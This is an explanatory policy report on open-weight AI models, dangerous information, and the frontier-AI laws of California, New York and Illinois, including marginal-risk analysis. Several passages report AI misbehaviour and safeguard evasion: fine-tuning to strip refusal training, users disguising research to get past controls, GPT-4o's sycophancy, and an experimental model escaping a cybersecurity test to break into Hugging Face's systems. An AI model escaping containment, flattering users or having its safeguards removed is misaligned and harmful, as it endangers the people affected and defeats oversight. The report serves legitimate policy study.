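# Open AI models, dangerous information and the choices before US state legislators

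## What open-weight models are and why state legislators worry about them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With most of the best-known chatbots, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send their questions there. State legislators in the US have been asking whether the law should treat a downloadable model differently, because it might explain how to cause mass harm. They worry about someone who downloads a capable model, runs it on a machine that no company can monitor, removes the training that makes it decline dangerous requests, and asks for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital's computers.

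Arguments for stricter and for looser rules on open-weight models start from the same technical facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes it as an open question whether some of these models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or get special exemptions, for example from reporting duties.

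### Weights, downloads and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text, and the resulting weights hold the finished model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing.

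A user who has that file on an office server or a rented cloud machine can run the model without any contact with the developer. But the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They therefore expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models are easier to run but generally less capable.

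Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This takes far less money and effort than the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes in its own format. The same technique can remove a model's habit of declining harmful requests, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who alters a model this way can post the copy for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

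People often call these models "open source". Strictly, an open-source model comes with its code, enough information about its training data, and a licence to use, study, change and share it. Most downloadable models don't meet that standard. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and come without their training code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. An exemption for "open-source" models in a bill could therefore cover a handful of research projects or nearly every downloadable model on the internet, depending on how the bill defines the term.

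AI models vary in how open they are. The most closed are available only inside the company that developed them. In order of increasing openness, a developer can offer a model to the public only through an app, let other companies' software query it, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own machines. More open still are models with downloadable weights, such as R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the most open releases add the training data and code, with or without limits on use. For misuse, the important step is making the weights downloadable. A licence can forbid military or criminal use, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms. They cite Meta's models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work that the licence prohibited.

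### What a developer controls, before and after release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models. Users gain broader access, more room to customise, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally, while the developer loses the power to rescind access and the power to monitor or moderate use. Losing those two powers means losing several separate controls, which are compared below, largely based on Casper and colleagues' account.

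| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can ask who a customer is and turn some away | Gone for private copies; a company that hosts the model may run its own checks |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs screen requests and answers for harmful content | The developer can supply them, but a user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can search its traffic for patterns of misuse | Gone for private copies |
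| Bans | The developer closes the account | Gone: a private copy needs no account |
| Patches | Every user gets the fix at once | Users choose whether to install it, and the old version still works |
| Withdrawal | The developer shuts the service | Websites can remove the file; existing copies still work |
| Refusal training | Part of the weights | Survives, until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Data filtering | Keeps hazardous material out of training | Survives, and is harder to undo |

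Only the last two survive in any strong sense, because they are properties of the weights themselves.

The developer of a closed model can monitor accounts and ban them, which gives it a chance to notice misuse and respond. In September 2026 McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had blocked multiple accounts whose use could have supported work on biological weapons. The company described five cases, some involving possible gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. If these users had been running a downloaded model, there would have been no accounts to find or block. Safeguards on closed models can also fail, as these users had got around controls meant to keep out certain regions and had disguised the purpose of their research.

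The difference between closed and open-weight models is clearest when the model itself is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Four months later the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

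It could not have recalled the first one. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without the developer's permission, and anyone who has it can post it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big hosting sites is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find another copy. Businesses that have built products on a flawed model keep the flaw until they choose to update. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps the choice available, but it delays whatever good the release would do. How much safety waiting adds depends on what other models are already out, which is the argument about marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what people can already do). Weights that are kept private could still be stolen,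 although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

This makes the decision to release a model very important. Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI trained adversarial versions of the larger model, imitating an attacker who wanted help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach the level the company labels "High" capability. This was a more demanding test than checking the model in its default state. But OpenAI used the fine-tuning methods of August 2025, and people can go on improving the released model for years.

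### What counts as hazardous information

In this debate, hazardous information means model output that would materially help someone cause mass harm, especially with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. It is hard to judge whether help is material, because much of the relevant science is already in textbooks and on public websites, and a model that repeats it may add little.

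The *public safety* section of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, distinguishes between a model that outputs existing dual-use information and one that acts as a subject-matter expert or laboratory assistant. The section describes dual-use information as information that could support the creation of a weapon but is not itself sensitive.

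The first kind consists of facts, such as those about a pathogen, which are the same for every reader and which a patient person can find in a library. The second kind is help fitted to one person's situation. The person describes what they tried and how it went wrong, and the model suggests the likely cause and what to change. Much of the value of such advice comes from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. A search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to diagnose the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a closed OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study tested answers to questions, so it does not show that a novice with the model could carry out the work, but it does show why the argument that "the information is already online" is weaker than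 it seems.

The distinction also matters in law, because a statute can exclude information that is already public in similar form. This exclusion is fairly simple to apply to a fact but much harder to apply to a diagnosis, where all the underlying information may be public but the advice itself has not been published. Researchers also disagree about who benefits most. Some think models mainly make people with expertise more efficient, while others think they enable people with little prior knowledge. A safeguard aimed at novices would do less if the first group is right.

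Cyberattacks are harder to treat as a problem of dangerous information, because a model can write a working program and, if it has access to a computer, run it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 article, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster's view that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which turns a chatbot into an agent able to act on its own. A rule about what a model may explain therefore covers only part of the problem. Attackers and defenders will also often want the same output.

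### The benefits on the other side

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use commercial models to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, including stolen credentials, stayed within the company's systems.

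Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, and this is only one case. Providers of closed models could also reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders special access, as Hall says some already do for researchers in defensive security. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Still, the episode is a reason not to equate "closed" with "safe", because the intruder, according to Hall, was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test.

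Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital, law firm or public agency that runs a model on its own equipment does not have to send its records to another company. The model can also work where the internet connection is poor.

Some studies of how models work internally, and some methods for making them safer, require direct access to the weights, which a chat window does not provide. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's statements about its model. Researchers benefit more when the developer also shares training data and code, because many questions cannot be answered from the weights alone.

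Local adaptation matters most to people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve. Developers have fine-tuned open models for minority languages and for specialised work such as legal drafting, without paying for a frontier training run. This lowers the cost of entering the market, which is the competition argument for open models. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems, and doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. A state law that binds only American companies would not apply to the makers of those seven models.

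The monetary value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to reason from older work on open-source software, which a 2024 study projected would contribute about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Such software cannot be retrained to give advice on weapons, so the comparison is evidence that open-weight models have benefits but little evidence of whether those benefits outweigh the risks.

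### Why the question has reached the states

No comprehensive federal statute governs frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for their developers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Congress has since produced drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state law. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act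 on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do it. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the electricity costs of AI. State legislators have gone ahead, knowing that the federal government may later override their laws. In October, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* on a hearing where lawmakers in California, which already had a frontier-model statute, questioned AI executives and experts.

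## State bills and laws on open models since 2024

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier-model bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have held developers responsible for some of what happened to a model after they released it. A year later he signed a much narrower law, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own versions. All three laws mainly require large developers to publish their plans for managing risk and to follow them. None of the laws exempts open-weight models or sets a safety standard that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights.

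### SB 1047 and the problem of copies

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, gives what appears to be the final text. That version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million worth of computing power.

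The bill centered on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and tampering, and build the ability to shut it down promptly. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

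The attorney general could have sued over violations and sought penalties and damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model with a $100 million computing bill, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

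Developers of open models said they could not comply because they cannot shut down or monitor copies that other people have downloaded. The bill would still have made them responsible for modified versions, and they feared lawsuits over models whose safeguards someone else had removed.

Wiener amended the bill several times, and some of the changes addressed these complaints. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to training runs and to copies "controlled by a developer". *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) likewise described it as a duty to be able to turn off models that companies directly control. A company would have needed the ability to shut down a model on its own servers, but not a copy somebody had downloaded.

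Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also became the developer of a new covered model and took on responsibility for it. That threshold was 30% of the computing power that brought an original model under the bill, so very few modifications would have met it. The final text also narrowed the definition of a covered model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an earlier version covered models that met the 10^26 threshold and those that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly.

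These changes did not resolve the hardest part of the complaint, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. The bill expressly counted removing safeguards as a modification, and it required the safety protocol to describe how the developer's tests accounted for modifications. A company planning to publish weights would therefore have had to test its model roughly as an attacker would use it, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

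The claim that compliance was impossible was therefore strong against a duty to shut down every copy, but weaker against the final bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety. A court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer could have released a model that stayed harmless after modification. If modification made the model dangerous and no safeguard could prevent that, publishing the weights would probably have been unlawful.

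Open model licences usually disclaim all liability, but the bill voided any contract term waiving liability for a violation or passing it on to users. Apparently through a drafting error, the bill's definition of a modified copy included copies fine-tuned below the 3 × 10^25 limit only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove safeguards. Courts might have had to decide whether the clauses on safeguard removal covered those copies anyway.

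### The veto and the move to disclosure

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 2025 analysis of the later bill, quotes his reasons. He objected mainly to the threshold, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone, but he wanted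 rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

None of these objections was specific to open-weight models, though the point about small models applies especially to small downloadable ones, which SB 1047 would not have covered. If Newsom was right about the danger, a law covering more models would be the obvious remedy. The laws that followed instead kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved most duties for companies with high revenue.

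After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group advised policymakers to concentrate on whether AI models create marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. It also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice on transparency and incident reporting but still used a threshold based on company size.

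The Assembly committee argued that a search engine might point someone to information about dangerous pathogens, whereas a frontier model could put that information together and guide the person in using it. It cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, collected information about potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise is weak evidence of marginal risk because no comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine. When the committee discussed open models specifically, the misuses it named were deepfake pornography and targeted propaganda, not weapons.

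In July 2025 the committee quoted the first International AI Safety Report's warning that rules based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Disclosure appeals to legislators facing this dilemma because it places a fairly small burden on developers and produces some of the missing evidence.

The bill became weaker in the Assembly. The committee's July amendments would have required annual audits from 2030. They would also have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, an ability that SB 1047 would have required. The enacted law contains neither provision. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

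Another change narrowed the law's treatment of hazardous information. The July text listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so it excludes a model that helps a human hacker attack a hospital. The definition does cover a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 1047 had covered precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure.

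Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk instead of the company's size, and to state that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. Legislators did not add that statement. On the question of size, they acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

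In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsors of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gave biological weapons more prominence in their argument. In a joint statement, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), they responded to a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant, and treated it as a reason to pass their bill. They relied on warnings from AI leaders and expert panels, and cited no measurements of how much a model helps in creating such threats.

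The bill that both houses passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it also covered some models made by distillation, the use of a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Developers often make small downloadable models this way.

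Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law. The amending bill, S.8828, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and the distillation clause.

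### What the enacted laws require

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, now law as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definitions are almost identical to those in New York's act and the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

All three states use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Neither threshold depends on how the developer releases the model. Each law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers publishing the weights.

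The states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
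- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, and reviews the evidence before deciding to release a model. The company chooses the content, and no state agency has to approve it. Once the framework is public, the company must comply with it or face penalties, which is the closest the enacted laws come to barring dangerous releases. For example, a company may publish weights above a certain level of capability unless it has promised in its framework never to do so. It can also change that promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

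Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk. This duty may produce few reports for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor private copies and might learn of an incident only from the police or the press.

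The table compares the three laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
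| Bar on releases that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | For copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
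| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Company filings from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and may consider extra reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file. Illinois has a similar requirement. Both states register companies this way without testing whether their models are safe. New York's law exempts academic research at the state's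 accredited colleges and universities.

The audit is the main thing Illinois adds. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could find out, for example, whether a developer ran the tests it had promised in its framework before it published a model's weights. But the law doesn't require an audit before each release, so the finding could come months after the weights were published, when they could no longer be recalled.

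California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that set the thresholds, after considering the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and others. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

### The public-information exclusion

All three laws exclude from their definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information in a model's output if people can already find that information in public in a "substantially similar form". To count as "publicly accessible", the information must come from somewhere besides a foundation model. The laws define a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. California legislators added the exclusion during the bill's passage, as one of several changes that the Assembly committee described as responses to the bill's opponents.

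The clause is easy to apply to a fact from a microbiology textbook, but harder to apply to a diagnosis of one user's failed experiment. A developer could argue that such advice is public because all the facts behind it are public. The word "form" counts against this argument, as does the committee's reasoning that a model differs from a search engine because it can combine scattered information and guide a user. The laws do not define "substantially similar", so a court may eventually have to.

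The meaning of "publicly accessible" is also unclear. An article on an open website surely qualifies. A journal article behind an expensive paywall might, and so might a thesis held only in one university's library. SB 1047 would have given courts more guidance, because its test was whether the information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Under that wording, a document that only a specialist could find might not have counted as public. SB 53 dropped "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", so on this point it excludes more information than SB 1047 would have.

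SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about the form and source of the information. SB 1047 did not require the public information to be in a form similar to the model's output. It also disregarded only information from another covered model or a copy of one, so a developer could have cited a smaller AI model's output as proof that the information was already public. The enacted laws rule out foundation models of any size as sources, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that DeepSeek's R1 already gives the same answer.

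Without that rule, the first open model to explain a dangerous process would make the explanation available to everyone, and later developers could then call it public and make their own releases look harmless. But the rule also means that a new release can pose a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it even if researchers find that it adds almost no risk. Researchers often count existing models as part of the baseline when they measure marginal risk, so a release that repeats what those models already explain may add very little.

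The rule may also become harder to apply as AI models write more of the web. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, it isn't obvious whether the source is the website or the model. If the website counts as the source, anyone could turn model output into public information by posting it.

The developer is the first to apply the exclusion, when it decides which risks to assess, and it does not need a state agency to agree. If it takes a broad view of what information is public, its published summary may show only that it found no catastrophic risk, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the assessment was strict. The exclusion covers only information, so it gives a developer no reason to ignore the possibility that a model will carry out a cyberattack by itself, even if the techniques are well known.

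### Securing weights that a company plans to publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by outsiders or by its own staff. This requirement is largely compatible with open-weight development because it covers the weights only until the company publishes them. After that, a download is not an unauthorised transfer, and the company has no further duty to keep those weights secret.

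Security still matters before release, because a thief who takes the weights during testing deprives the company of the choice not to publish. A developer of open models may also hold versions it never means to release, such as a copy without refusal training or one its staff have trained to help an attacker. The framework has to cover the security of those versions too, even after the public model comes out.

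The laws word their rules on reporting incidents differently, omitting "unreleased". A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, if it results in death or injury. Stripping out a model's safeguards is probably not an unauthorised modification if the licence allows all modifications, but it could be if the licence forbids it. A developer with a restrictive licence might therefore have to report on an additional ground, although developers would have to report harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk under either licence.

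### Three developers

To see the differences between developers, suppose that three organisations are working on open-weight models in 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force.

Company A is American, has $2 billion in annual revenue, and publishes the weights of a model it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Laboratory B is based abroad, has $200 million in revenue, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It also publishes the weights, which people in all three states download. Start-up C fine-tunes A's model with a tiny fraction of the original computing power and posts the result online.

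| Duty | Company A | Laboratory B | Start-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Register with the state (New York and Illinois) | Yes | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) | Yes | No | No |
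| Exposure to the main civil penalties | Yes | No | No |

Company A has the most duties, but it may still publish the weights. It must assess the model as it promised in its framework, publish summaries of the results and report serious incidents to the states. It must test versions with the safeguards removed if its framework requires this. If the framework does not cover such versions, the laws do not clearly oblige A to test them, although it must still describe how it assesses catastrophic risk. New York's act also allows a large developer to argue in its defence that someone else was responsible for a harm, and A would presumably blame whoever had altered its model.

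Laboratory B's duties are much lighter, even though its model is nearly as large and just as easy to download. It must produce a short transparency report, report incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law covers only large frontier developers. A state would find it hard to enforce even these duties against a laboratory with no office or assets in the US. If B had trained its model with less than 10^26 operations, it would have no duties under these laws. The trade associations raised a similar case when they cited DeepSeek.

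B's ownership could change the result because the $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the laboratory, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small research team inside a big foreign technology group would therefore count as a large developer, while an independent laboratory with an equally capable model would not.

Start-up C has no duties under the three laws. To be a frontier developer in California or New York, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power, and C has used very little. The Illinois definition is worded more loosely, but the natural reading is the same. C would still have no duties if its fine-tuning removed every safeguard that A built. The laws also don't cover the website where C posts its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements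 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act.

Under SB 1047, C would still have fallen far below the threshold for being a developer with duties of its own. But before releasing its model, A would have had to consider what someone like C might do to it, and to hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. The enacted laws require A to consider this only as far as its own framework commits it to, and they do not require C to consider it at all. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so an attacker who used C's model would still face criminal charges, and victims could try an ordinary negligence claim against C or A. They would have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its model had made a real difference to the attack.

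## The argument about marginal risk

Much of the debate about restricting open-weight models also centers on whether a model makes a real difference to an attack. According to the marginal-risk argument, legislators should judge a release by how much it adds to existing risk. If a textbook, a search engine or another downloadable model would give an attacker the same help, blocking the release loses the model's benefits and prevents no harm.

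The principle of marginal risk is hard to fault but difficult to apply, because what existing tools already do depends on which tools one counts, and every release adds to the list.

### A six-step test and a federal recommendation

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the argument into a method borrowed from computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

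1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the method on two cases and got opposite answers, so it does not always clear open models. They judged the marginal risk low in the search for software flaws. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and patch the flaws first, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for it. They judged the marginal risk higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already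 existed, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then run it on a phone or laptop. Victims had already come to harm, and the defences looked weak.

The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that AI agents could find previously unknown software flaws and that state-linked groups were using AI in real operations. Anyone updating the assessment today would have to redo most of its steps.

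Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. The incomplete studies could still be correct, but they could not show an added risk by themselves. The method also does not settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the risks against the benefits and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

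The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, used similar reasoning in its July 2024 report, which President Biden's executive order had required. It considered three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while keeping the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

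NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from search engines and other technologies, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition reflects that nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. But NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

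Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as acknowledging that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of what models will do. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may come too late to prevent its release.

The recommendation is best read as a judgment about the models of mid-2024. It was not a finding that open weights are safe. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still found it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

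Bengio and colleagues treat marginal risk as one possible approach to open-weight models. They define it as how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies pose. They say that the effect of a release depends heavily on context, and that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases. They advise developers not to release open weights without evaluating the risks, including those of altered versions.

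### Measuring what a model adds

Suppose that a person attempting some task has a chance of success p0 without the model and p1 with it. There are two common ways to express the difference:

- absolute uplift = p1 − p0
- relative uplift = p1 ÷ p0

Raising the chance from 1% to 3% is a relative uplift of 3 but an absolute uplift of only 2 percentage points. Raising it from 40% to 60% is a relative uplift of only 1.5 but an absolute uplift of 20 points. A statement that a model "triples" someone's chances could therefore describe a negligible danger or a grave one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating risk in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

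Most dangerous projects have several stages, and a model may help with only some of them. If a project has three independent stages, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of success at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9%. A test of that stage alone would show an absolute uplift of 80 percentage points, but the uplift for the whole project is 0.8 points. Kapoor and colleagues made the related point that access to information may not be the main barrier to biological weapons, and that intervening at a later stage might be more effective.

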